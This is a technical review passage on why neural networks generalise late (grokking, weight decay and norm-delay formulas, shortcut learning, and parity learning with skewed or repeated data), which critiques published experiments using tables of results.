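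### Dataset size and the return to memorisation

A general rule works unchanged on new examples, so its efficiency shouldn't depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as it memorises more examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predict a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, weight decay should favour memorisation.

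They tested this with one-layer transformers on modular addition with P = 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained some networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same outputs as the dataset grew, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit did not. But the results varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than the generalising ones.

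The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised, then continued training on a small subset. Test accuracy fell from very high to near zero when the subset was below a certain size. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The theory predicts this because decay strength changes how fast the network moves but not which circuit is more efficient.

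Ungrokking is the strongest evidence in the paper. The network started with the right rule and answered every remaining example correctly, so mistakes did not cause it to lose the rule. The researchers had only removed examples, so it was not replacing old knowledge with new either. They found similar results on other tasks.

If the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network might end up with a mixture of both and reach only moderate test accuracy. The theory permits this result, called semi-grokking, but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues ran 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12–16% of all pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at moderate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have done so with more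 training.

### A formula for the delay

Varma and colleagues explain which circuit wins but not how long the change takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* estimates the time from the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights. Let V be the sum of squared weights. If V must fall from V_before, when the network has just fitted the training set, to V_after, when it generalises, then

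delay ≈ ln(V_before / V_after) / (effective decay rate).

The formula has a logarithm because weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights at each step. It gives the delay only up to a constant factor, but a simple case assumes that weight decay alone changes V. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999 and V by about 0.998. In one set of runs, V was 2,648 when the network had fitted its training set and 266 after it generalised. The fall should take

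ln(2,648 / 266) / 0.002 = 2.30 / 0.002 ≈ 1,150 steps.

The measured delay was about 990 steps. The table makes the same comparison for other strengths of weight decay, with ten runs at each.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | V when training set fitted | V later | Delay from weight decay alone | Approximate measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
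| 0.1 | 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,150 | 990 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 599 | 602 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 | – | 232 | – | – |

Truong and colleagues distinguish three regimes of weight decay. With weak decay the network keeps its memorised solution, with intermediate decay it generalises after a delay, and with strong decay it has trouble learning at all.

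The evidence for a separate weak regime is limited because those runs lasted only 15,000 steps. At a weight decay of 0.1, the delay was about 12,000 steps. At 0.01 it should be roughly ten times as long, so these networks may simply have needed more time.

The match in the intermediate regime is also weaker evidence than it looks. V_after is the value of V at the end of training, which stopped soon after the network generalised. If V falls at a steady rate, the formula will give roughly the time that has passed, whatever caused the network to generalise.

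A forecast made before the network generalises would be a better test. Truong and colleagues propose estimating the final value of V from the 50 to 100 steps after the network has fitted its training set. Over 60 runs, the formula's mean error was 34.6%, and it overestimated the delay in 57. All the runs used the same learning rate and weight decay, and the standard deviation of the delay was about 19% of its mean, so always guessing the mean delay would probably have been more accurate.

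Each step shrinks the weights by the product of the learning rate and weight decay, so the two should affect the delay in the same way. But when Truong and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average time to generalise rose much more, by a factor of roughly 120, from 840 to about 100,000 steps. Weight decay alone would not explain this unless the ratio of the norms also changed greatly.

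In another task, sparse parity, the label is the parity of a few of the inputs. The networks fitted the training set and generalised at about the same time, and V then grew by 64–97%. The formula doesn't apply here, because the networks had no larger memorised solution to move away from.

### Applying the formula to shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the formula to networks that first learn a shortcut. They replace V_before with V_sc, the squared norm of the shortcut solution, and V_after with V_st, the squared norm of a solution based on the core rule. The delay is then proportional to ln(V_sc/V_st) divided by the effective decay rate. They predict the same three regimes as for grokking.

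The extension depends on the shortcut needing larger weights than the core rule. Truong and Truong argue that it does, because a shortcut concentrates its prediction in a few strong features. But they also argue that networks reach the shortcut first because it has the smaller norm, and the two claims can't both be true of the same pair of solutions.

In the linear model of Puli and colleagues, either the shortcut or the core feature can require smaller weights, depending on the number of minority examples. In the example from the previous section, using the shortcut and memorising the minority examples takes smaller weights than using the core feature only if there are fewer than about 74 minority examples. Weight decay would favour the shortcut below that number and the core feature above it. This threshold resembles the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues, but it applies to the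 number of minority examples.

Truong and Truong tested their theory on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own colour, which matched the label on 95% of training images. They trained a small image network for 200 epochs at seven strengths of weight decay, then measured its accuracy on images without borders.

| Weight decay | Change in the squared norm | Accuracy without borders |
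|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | grows, then falls by less than 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norm behaved differently in the three ranges, as predicted, but accuracy didn't match the prediction. Accuracy without borders was highest when weight decay was weak, which is where the shortcut should persist according to the theory. The delay also didn't grow in proportion to 1/(weight decay). The correlation between the two was −0.43, but seven settings are too few to establish a negative trend.

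Results for ResNet-18, a larger network, fit the theory better. Its accuracy without borders was 60.0% at a weight decay of 0.01, 69.8% at 0.1 and 49.5% at 1.0. With batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over a batch of examples, accuracy at the same settings was 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. The middle setting was best both times, though the comparison appears to rest on single runs.

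However, a smaller norm was not enough to improve accuracy. With group normalisation, a different method of rescaling, the squared norm fell 67% from its peak, about as much as with batch normalisation, but accuracy was only 50.5%.

Truong and Truong also kept weight decay at 0.1 and varied how often the border matched the label. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% at a minority share of 0.5, 74.8% at 0.2, 58.5% at 0.05 and 10.2% at zero, which is about chance for ten classes. When the border is always right, the network has no exceptions to memorise, so there is no clear reason why weight decay would favour the core rule. Weight decay alone did not produce the change here. The network also needed minority examples, though the result doesn't show whether they matter because of their gradients, the information they contain or the resources needed to memorise them.

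On natural images with a shortcut, weight decay had little effect. A small network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at all six decay strengths. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut feature, it fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as decay increased from 0.001 to 1.0.

Truong and Truong argue that the formula fails when a condition they call clean norm separation is not met. The condition requires the change from shortcut to core rule to follow the norm closely and to be sharp compared with the delay. Researchers can confirm this only by observing the change, so the condition is little help in predicting when the formula will work. The delay law, its extension to shortcuts and the follow-up experiment below share a lead author, and independent replication is still needed.

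### Holding the weight norm fixed

The norm and test accuracy could change together without one causing the other. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm directly. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the pairs for modular addition with P = 59. In ordinary training, the network generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. In other runs, once the network had memorised the training pairs, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of this value.

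They repeated the experiment with a one-layer attention network that had no layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales a network's internal values on each example. The table gives the median over 16 runs of the number of steps to generalise.

| Norm held at, relative to ordinary training | Two-layer network | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
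| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

In the two-layer network, holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the delay over most of this range. The effect was weaker above 1.25 times the usual norm. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.008 had a smaller effect, shortening the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

This is good evidence that the norm affects timing, but it contradicts the simplest version of the weight-decay account, because the norm did not have to fall to a particular value before the networks generalised. The networks also moved from memorisation to the rule even though rescaling the weights undid the uniform shrinking that weight decay had just applied.

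The efficiency argument can explain this result. When the norm is fixed, the network can lower its loss by shifting more of that norm to the efficient circuit. A larger norm would make the memorised answers more confident and their residuals smaller, leaving less gradient to drive the change. This may be why the delay increases so steeply with the norm, although Truong and colleagues did not test the explanation.

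A single rescaling had little effect, because the weight norm soon returned to its usual path. Holding the norm below its usual value sped up generalisation, but no more than stronger weight decay would have. On sparse parity, holding the norm high or low had the same effect as changing the weight decay.

Layer normalisation greatly weakened the effect. When the attention network included it, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalisation by at most a factor of about two. Layer normalisation largely cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it, so the total norm no longer determines the size of the outputs. Most language models use normalisation, so their total weight norm is a poor guide to when a late change will happen.

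### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but note that grokking is slower and often much harder to produce without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias towards efficient circuits. One possible source of this bias is the slow drift towards large margins that Soudry and colleagues proved for linear models.

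Truong and colleagues review several other results that are hard to explain by a falling norm:

- Golechha (2024) reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm increased.
- Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse part of a network generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm.
- Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking by favouring other properties, such as having few non-zero weights, and the norm often grew as the network generalised.

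Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In the lazy phase, the network fits the training data using features that hardly change from their random starting values. It generalises later, when it begins to learn features suited to the task. They showed this in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay. On this account, the delay depends on how long the network relies on its initial features, so the delay could change even without weight decay.

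Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors may explain why weight decay so often seems necessary. Without regularisation, the outputs on training examples keep growing until the computer rounds the probability of the correct label to exactly 1. The residual is then zero, so learning stops. In 32-bit arithmetic with two labels, this happens at a margin of about 17. Prieto and colleagues changed the calculation to avoid this problem, and their networks grokked without weight decay. In such cases, weight decay may help mainly by keeping the outputs small enough that the gradient doesn't become zero.

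The slingshots mentioned earlier are another possible cause of late change. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. When the gradients have been tiny for a long time, this estimate is tiny too, and it takes time to rise if a gradient suddenly increases. With Adam's usual settings, the first step after the increase can be about three times the learning rate, and the next ones can be larger. These steps can disrupt a solution that had been stable for thousands of steps.

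*The Slingshot Mechanism* links such bursts to grokking, especially without weight decay. Grokking does not require these bursts, since most of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained grokked without them. But the bursts show that the optimiser, rather than weight decay or a group of large errors, can cause a late change in accuracy.

### A test with the minority share held fixed

If weight decay drives the late change, doubling it while keeping the minority share fixed should roughly halve the delay, as long as the network can still learn both solutions and the ratio of the two norms does not change. If minority gradients drive the change instead, its timing at a fixed weight decay should depend mainly on the minority examples.

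The modular addition results fit the first prediction, since the delay was about 12 times as long at a weight decay of 0.1 as at 1.0. But the task has no minority group, so it can't be used to compare the two causes. The coloured-border experiment can, and its delay did not follow the strength of weight decay when the minority share was fixed at 0.05. Stronger weight decay also barely changed the success rate of Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head parity networks at r = 0.9, though the success rate measures how often the change occurs, not when.

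The test should keep both the number and the share of minority examples fixed, because the number affects how much it takes to memorise them. Weight decay also alters the first phase of training. In the modular-addition runs, V was five times as large at a decay of 0.1 as at 1.0 by the time the network had fitted its training set. Researchers could avoid this problem by training one network until it fits every minority example, then training identical copies of it further with different strengths of weight decay.

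## The view that skewed data makes the rule easier to find

On the main parity task, Chou and Hoang's two-layer, two-head networks almost never learned the core rule from balanced data, even though every example had a large residual. Large errors help only if the gradient indicates which weight changes would reduce them. On this view, balanced data gives almost no such indication, but skewed data gives more because the label correlates with something simple when a shortcut is right on 90% of the examples. Gradient descent can start from that correlation. This explanation doesn't require the majority to saturate or the minority's errors to dominate the gradient.

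### Why balanced parity is hard

Suppose each input is a list of random bits, written as +1 or −1. The parity of a set of bits is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1. If two quantities are each +1 and −1 equally often, their correlation is the average of their product, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time.

If the label is x₁x₂x₃, knowing x₁ and x₂ doesn't help predict it, because x₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is uncorrelated with each single bit and with the product of any two, and only the product of all three gives information about it.

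*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity, where k of the n bits determine the label. A guess that includes all but one of the right bits is correct 50% of the time, the same as a guess that includes none of them, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a wrong guess is close. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits.

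Roughly k log n examples contain enough information to identify the right set, so the difficulty is computational. An algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, needs on the order of nᵏ such averages.

### Hidden progress

Networks can still learn small cases. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 determined the label. In every setting, at least 20% of runs at one or more learning rates reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most designs, accuracy hardly changed for a long time and then rose abruptly.

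The timing of success suggests that training is not a random search that eventually gets lucky. A random search would sometimes succeed very early, and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's initial weights, and changing the random order of examples made little difference.

Barak and colleagues instead found what they call hidden progress, in which the weights steadily improve while loss and accuracy stay flat. The average gradient at the start of training already differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. Each step enlarges this difference until the relevant bits determine the output. They prove that the error rate of one simplified network stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before it learns the rule.

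Balanced parity therefore provides a weak signal, which gets much weaker as k increases.

### The staircase property

A hard rule becomes easier to learn if simpler parts of it also affect the target. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, give the example

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

For the input +1, −1, −1, the three terms are 1, −1 and 1, so the target is 1. The target correlates with x₁ alone, so a network can learn that term first. It can then use x₁ to find x₁x₂, and x₁x₂ to find x₁x₂x₃, adding only one bit at each step.

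A function has the staircase property if every term with two or more bits contains another of the function's terms with exactly one bit fewer. The single term x₁x₂x₃ doesn't have this property. Neither does x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, which has no two-bit term, so the network would have to find x₂ and x₃ together.

Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network on inputs of 30 bits. It learned a staircase of ten terms almost perfectly, learning the terms in order of size. With the same settings, it made no progress on the product of the ten bits alone. They also proved that a simplified network trained one layer at a time can learn functions with the staircase property in time polynomial in the number of bits.

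In these experiments, the target itself includes the smaller terms. An ordinary parity label has only one term, so any simpler correlations must come from how the training examples are chosen.

### Biased inputs and curricula

One way to create such correlations is to make +1 more common than −1. Let μ be the average value of a bit. The covariance of a bit with the label measures how much the two vary together after subtracting their averages. For a parity of k bits, it is

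- μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹ for each relevant bit
- 0 for each irrelevant bit.

On balanced inputs, μ is zero and no single bit, relevant or irrelevant, is correlated with the label. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.75, then μ is 0.5, and for k = 3 each relevant bit has a covariance of about 0.19 with the label. A learner can then identify the relevant bits one at a time.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) tested this with the parity of 20 bits out of 100. A parity this large needs a strong bias, because the covariance is only about 0.0000014 when each bit is +1 with probability 0.75, compared with about 0.037 when the probability is 39/40.

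On strongly biased data, the network's training loss quickly fell to zero, but it still made substantial errors on balanced inputs. When each bit has a 39/40 probability of being +1, an input has between 97 and 98 bits equal to +1 on average, whereas a balanced input has about 50. The training set therefore contains almost no balanced inputs. Biased data can reveal which bits matter without teaching the network how the rule works on balanced inputs.

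Cornacchia and Mossel use a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training examples, in which the network trains on biased inputs first and balanced ones afterwards. They prove that a two-layer network can then learn the parity of k bits, for any even k, with computation that grows as a power of the input length, where the exponent does not depend on k. On balanced inputs alone, gradient methods of limited precision need computation with an exponent that increases with k.

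A curriculum can also fail. Suppose the label is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1, and the parity of a completely different set when many are. If the first stage contains only inputs of one kind, the network learns nothing about the other set from that stage. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that, for any fixed number of stages, the curriculum fails on some rule of this type.

Their method also requires a supply of examples with any chosen bias, but in practice the training set is usually fixed. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) therefore studies a fixed mixture of biased and balanced inputs. If the biased share is below about 1/d⁴ for inputs of d bits, training in random order takes at least about d² steps for parities of six or more bits. Training takes only about d steps, ignoring logarithmic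 factors, if the biased examples come first. Rare biased examples have little effect on the average gradient, so the network benefits from them only if it trains on them separately.

### Partial correlations in the five-number tasks

The following calculation applies these ideas to Chou and Hoang's tasks. It is an illustration, not a published result.

In the task where the first number is the shortcut, let xᵢ be +1 if number i is even and −1 if it is odd. The label is x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, and the shortcut is right whenever x₂x₃x₄x₅ is +1. If the sequences are otherwise random within each group, the correlation between the label and x₁ is

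r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1.

The best prediction of the label from x₁ alone, in terms of squared error, is (2r − 1)x₁. If the network subtracts this from the label, the covariance of the remainder with the full parity is

1 − (2r − 1)² = 4r(1 − r).

| r | Correlation of label with first number's parity | Most parities to find at once | Remaining covariance with full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
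| 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 0 |

On balanced data, the network has to learn all five parities together. On skewed data, it can learn the first and then the other four, which reduces the largest jump from five to four. This gain is modest and falls short of a full staircase, because no product of two, three or four of the parities correlates with the label at any majority share.

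The last column shows that skewing the data leaves less signal for the rest of the rule, although the stronger shortcut gives the network a clearer starting point. If both effects matter, the best majority share should lie between 0.5 and 1.

At r = 1, x₂x₃x₄x₅ is always +1, so the first number alone determines every label. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* that networks in this position tend to learn the solution that multiplies the fewest numbers together. They proved this for several simplified networks and observed it in transformers. Such a network would use only the first number and fail on every minority example. Minority examples are therefore still necessary on this view, because they contain information about the rest of the rule.

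In the largest-number task, the label's correlation with the parity of the largest number is also 2r − 1. Each of the five numbers is the largest in roughly a fifth of sequences, so at r = 0.9 the label also correlates at about 0.16 with the parity of each individual number. This gives the network five weak clues, whereas the balanced version has essentially none.

The theory fits these tasks only loosely. Its main results concern inputs with many bits, where the difficulty is finding the few relevant ones. These tasks have only five numbers, and all of them matter, so the network doesn't have to find the relevant ones. Each number is also still even half the time, so the results on biased inputs don't apply directly.

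The inputs are also integers, so the network must learn which of the 20 values are odd. In balanced data, no single number gives a direct clue about this, but a parity shortcut does. The network could then use what it learns from the shortcut for the core rule.

Chou and Hoang's measurements partly support this possibility. In two-layer, two-head networks, the heads' output tracked the parity of individual numbers much more closely at r = 0.9 than on balanced data. But the one-layer, one-head networks came close to the same level at r = 0.9 and kept using the shortcut. Learning which numbers are odd may help, but the network also needs a way to combine that information. Some one-layer networks succeeded on balanced data, so a useful shortcut isn't always necessary.

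### Small datasets and chance correlations

Even a balanced dataset has small chance correlations. Their typical size is about 1/√N for N examples, so they are larger in smaller datasets. This might explain why repeating a small dataset can speed up learning.

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found this effect when training transformers to compute greatest common divisors, multiplication with remainders, and matrix eigenvalues. For a fixed number of training steps, transformers that repeatedly saw a smaller set of examples did better than those that saw a larger set once. In a companion paper, *Repeated Examples Help Learn Arithmetic* (2024), they report that the networks learned multiplication with remainders only from small training sets. Networks also learned faster when they saw a small random subset repeatedly alongside ordinary samples from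 the remaining data. Because the subset was random, how often an example appeared was unrelated to its difficulty or to any shortcut.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) examined the cause in *Less Data, Faster Training* by training a two-layer network to compute the parity of 6 bits out of 20. The network learned the rule in about 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, but took more than 2,000 steps when trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used the whole dataset, so the smaller set reduced the total computation by a factor of about 100, and random variation between batches can't explain the difference.

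They then tested whether chance biases in the inputs were responsible. When they chose a small dataset in which every bit was balanced, both overall and within each label, the network learned just as quickly. They also trained networks on fresh examples with the same bit frequencies as a small sample. This helped much less than repeating a small dataset, unless the frequencies came from fewer than 32 examples.

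Liu and colleagues conclude that small datasets mainly change how fast the layers grow relative to each other. In a two-layer network, the gradient for the first layer is proportional to the second layer's weights, which start small. Chance correlations make the second layer grow sooner, and this speeds up learning in the first layer, where the network has to find the relevant bits.

They prove a version of this for a simplified network that learns a two-bit parity from inputs of d bits. At the start of training, the true rule contributes about 1/d to the second layer's growth, while chance correlations contribute about 1/√N. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, these are about 0.01 and 0.03, so most of the early growth comes from chance.

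In the most direct test of this explanation, Liu and colleagues first trained a network on a small dataset with random labels, then switched to a large dataset with correct labels. The network learned nothing about the rule in the first stage, but the speedup was similar to that from a small dataset with correct labels. Changing the initial size of each layer's weights, or giving the layers different learning rates, removed the advantage of small datasets on the parity task. In transformers, similar changes to the query and key weights reduced the advantage.

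These results weaken the claim that skewed data helps because its correlations point towards the core rule. A shortcut may instead help because learning it makes some of the weights grow. This explanation could also apply to Chou and Hoang's networks, although their shortcut is a strong correlation in the data rather than a result of chance. If weight growth is what matters, two-layer networks should learn the core rule from balanced data once each layer has a suitable learning rate or initial scale.

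### Limits on the benefit of repetition

The benefit of small datasets also depends on the type of network and the length of training. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simpler fully connected networks on parity tasks in which about half the input bits were relevant. The table shows the transformers' average accuracy under two training budgets. The fixed budget was 10,000 steps, while the scaled budget increased with the number of examples so that the network saw each one about 320 times.

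| Training examples | Fixed budget, 18 bits: training / test | Scaled budget, 18 bits: training / test | Scaled budget, 22 bits: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% | 83.1% / 49.5% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% | 82.2% / 50.6% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% | 90.4% / 59.7% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% | 87.6% / 60.0% |
| 240,000 | – | 100% / 100% | 77.1% / 70.2% |

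With a fixed budget, test accuracy was highest with 8,000 examples. The network memorised much of the smallest dataset without learning the rule, and had hardly begun to fit the largest. With a scaled budget, larger datasets gave better test accuracy. Diversity still slowed fitting in the 22-bit task, where training accuracy was lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000, even after ten times as many steps.

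The fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, even with a fixed budget. They could reliably learn the task for inputs of up to 16 bits with 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits with 80,000. Paren's fully connected networks used a different optimiser from those of Liu and colleagues, so the two results don't directly conflict, but Paren's result shows that less data isn't always better for this type of network.

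Liu and colleagues also don't expect the effect to be directly visible in much ordinary language data, which already contains many near-duplicates and often lacks clear structure. They think it is more likely in structured tasks such as formal reasoning.

### Uneven frequencies

Other experiments keep the data diverse but make some examples much more common than others. Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers to find the largest integer that divides two numbers. When the training numbers were uniformly distributed, the networks learned at most 38 of the first 100 possible answers. With a log-uniform distribution, in which numbers from 1 to 10 are as common as numbers from 10 to 100, they learned 73. All tests used uniformly distributed numbers, according to an earlier version, *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), so the skewed training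 data improved performance on unskewed inputs.

A log-uniform distribution of the answers increased the total to 91. This second gain is weaker support for skewed data because the log-uniform distribution made the answers more balanced. In random pairs of integers, a greatest common divisor of g occurs with frequency proportional to 1/g², so a log-uniform distribution makes large answers more common.

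In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested uneven frequencies in a setting closer to language modelling. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The test biographies described the same people in new wording, so the model could not rely on remembering exact sentences.

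The network first learned how common each attribute was, then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, during which it developed the attention patterns it needed to retrieve a fact from a person's name. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed that these patterns mattered when they trained a new network with patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

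They then made some people more common than others by setting each person's frequency in proportion to 1/rank^α. At α = 0.7, for example, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the person ranked 1,000th. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the network overfitted the most common people.

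The skew also caused a later problem, because the network learned facts about the rarest people more slowly. Training on a subset of people first, and then on everyone equally, reduced both problems. The network ended up with more knowledge than it did under any fixed distribution, especially when there were many people.

In this case, training on frequent examples builds the circuit, and the model then uses it for rare ones. The saturation hypothesis reverses these roles, since large errors on the rarer group build the circuit for the core rule. However, the same method of retrieving facts works for people who appear often in the data and people who appear rarely, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when frequent examples favour a rule that fails on rare ones.

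### Simple features that do not help

Partial correlations can also make the rule harder to learn. Paren combined one strong feature, a parity that always gave the right label, with five weak features, which were simpler parities that used separate parts of the input and were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network reached about 99.9% training accuracy. But when the weak features had four or six bits, the networks struggled to use a strong feature of ten or more bits. When a single parity was the only feature, both types reliably learned it from inputs of up to 16 bits with the same number of examples.

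The weak features shared no inputs with the strong feature, so learning them didn't provide part of the core rule, whereas learning a lower term in a staircase does. In Chou and Hoang's tasks, by contrast, a network that learns the shortcut has already computed one of the five parities that the core rule needs.

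## Is the large minority gradient a cause or a by-product?

A network that relies on a shortcut gets minority examples wrong, so it has large gradients on them whether or not it ever learns the core rule. These gradients could therefore be a by-product of using the shortcut, although Chou and Hoang say they drive the network away from it. To show that the gradients are a cause, researchers would need to find either that they already differ between networks that will later leave the shortcut and networks that won't, or that changing them changes the outcome.

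### Gradient ratios in the parity networks

In the main parity task, Chou and Hoang computed the average gradients over majority and minority examples separately throughout training, and recorded the ratio of their sizes (minority to majority) and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. The table gives averages over 30 runs at the end of training, alongside r/(1 − r), the size ratio at any point where the average training gradient is zero.

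| Network | r | r/(1 − r) | Measured ratio | Final cosine | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −0.46 | 10 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.37 | −0.95 | 2 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.84 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.57 | −0.50 | 13 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 9.0 | 16.82 | −0.08 | 23 |

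The one-layer, one-head networks never stopped relying on the shortcut at r = 0.9. Their minority gradient was 8.84 times as large as their majority gradient, and the cosine between the two was −0.98. These values are close to the 9 and −1 of any network whose training has stalled. A minority gradient about nine times as large as the majority's is therefore not enough to make a network learn the core rule.

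Chou and Hoang describe minority examples as producing roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient signal at r = 0.9. This ratio compares the average example from each group, but only a tenth of the training examples are in the minority. Weighted by group size, the minority's contribution to the gradient in the one-layer networks is about the same as the majority's (0.1 × 8.84 = 0.88, compared with 0.90). In the two-layer, two-head networks, it is about 1.9 times the majority's.

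The cosine is more informative than the ratio. In the two-weight model from the first section, the ratio is also 9 at the shortcut's balance point, but the cosine is 0 because the two gradients oppose each other only along the shortcut. That network would start learning the core rule immediately. In the one-layer networks, where the cosine was −0.98, the two groups' contributions to the total gradient nearly cancelled, leaving a total about a fifth as large as either one. These networks therefore had large minority errors but little gradient in any direction, including towards the core rule.

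### Successful and unsuccessful runs

In the two-layer networks, the ratios of minority to majority gradient at r = 0.9 exceed 9, which could be used to reply to Chou and Hoang. The mean ratio is 16.8 with two heads and 26.7 with one. A few extreme runs raise the one-head mean, but the median is still 12.1. Chou and Hoang treat 9 as a minimum that follows from the group sizes, and suggest that the reorganisation itself reduces the majority's gradient further. If so, the reorganisation produces the excess above 9 and can't have been started by it.

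The excess also doesn't track success closely:

- Two-layer networks with one head had a higher mean ratio than those with two, but fewer successes (16 compared with 23).
- One-layer networks with two heads had a ratio of 10.6, but only one of 30 succeeded.
- At r = 0.7, two-layer, two-head networks had a ratio barely above 2.3, yet 13 succeeded.

The final cosine distinguishes successful runs from unsuccessful ones better. In all four configurations where Chou and Hoang report both outcomes, the gradients were less opposed in the successful runs.

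| Network | r | Final cosine, successful runs | Final cosine, unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | −0.138 | −0.617 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | −0.587 | −0.979 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.7 | −0.087 | −0.813 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | 0.097 | −0.649 |

However, these values come from the end of training, after the successful networks had learned the core rule. A network that uses one computation for both groups no longer has to raise one group's loss to lower the other's, so success may have caused the change in cosine. Every configuration in the first table also had strongly opposed gradients at some point, with an average minimum cosine of −0.978 or lower. The successful networks were therefore once in much the same state as the networks whose gradients stayed opposed.

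The cosine also varies widely among successful runs. For two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, its standard deviation is 0.697 over all runs but at most 0.16 over the unsuccessful ones. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 among the successful runs, which is larger than if their values were spread evenly from −1 to 1. Many of these networks must therefore have ended with strongly opposed or strongly aligned gradients, even though the average of 0.097 suggests that the gradients were close to perpendicular.

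Reducing the conflict between the gradients is not enough for success either. On balanced data, the conflict ended in 28 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks, but none learned the core rule. Chou and Hoang conclude that the end of the conflict accompanies generalisation but does not produce it on its own. The ratio of 0.99 fits their view that these networks failed because neither gradient dominated, but that explanation depends on the correlation between imbalance and success it is meant to explain.

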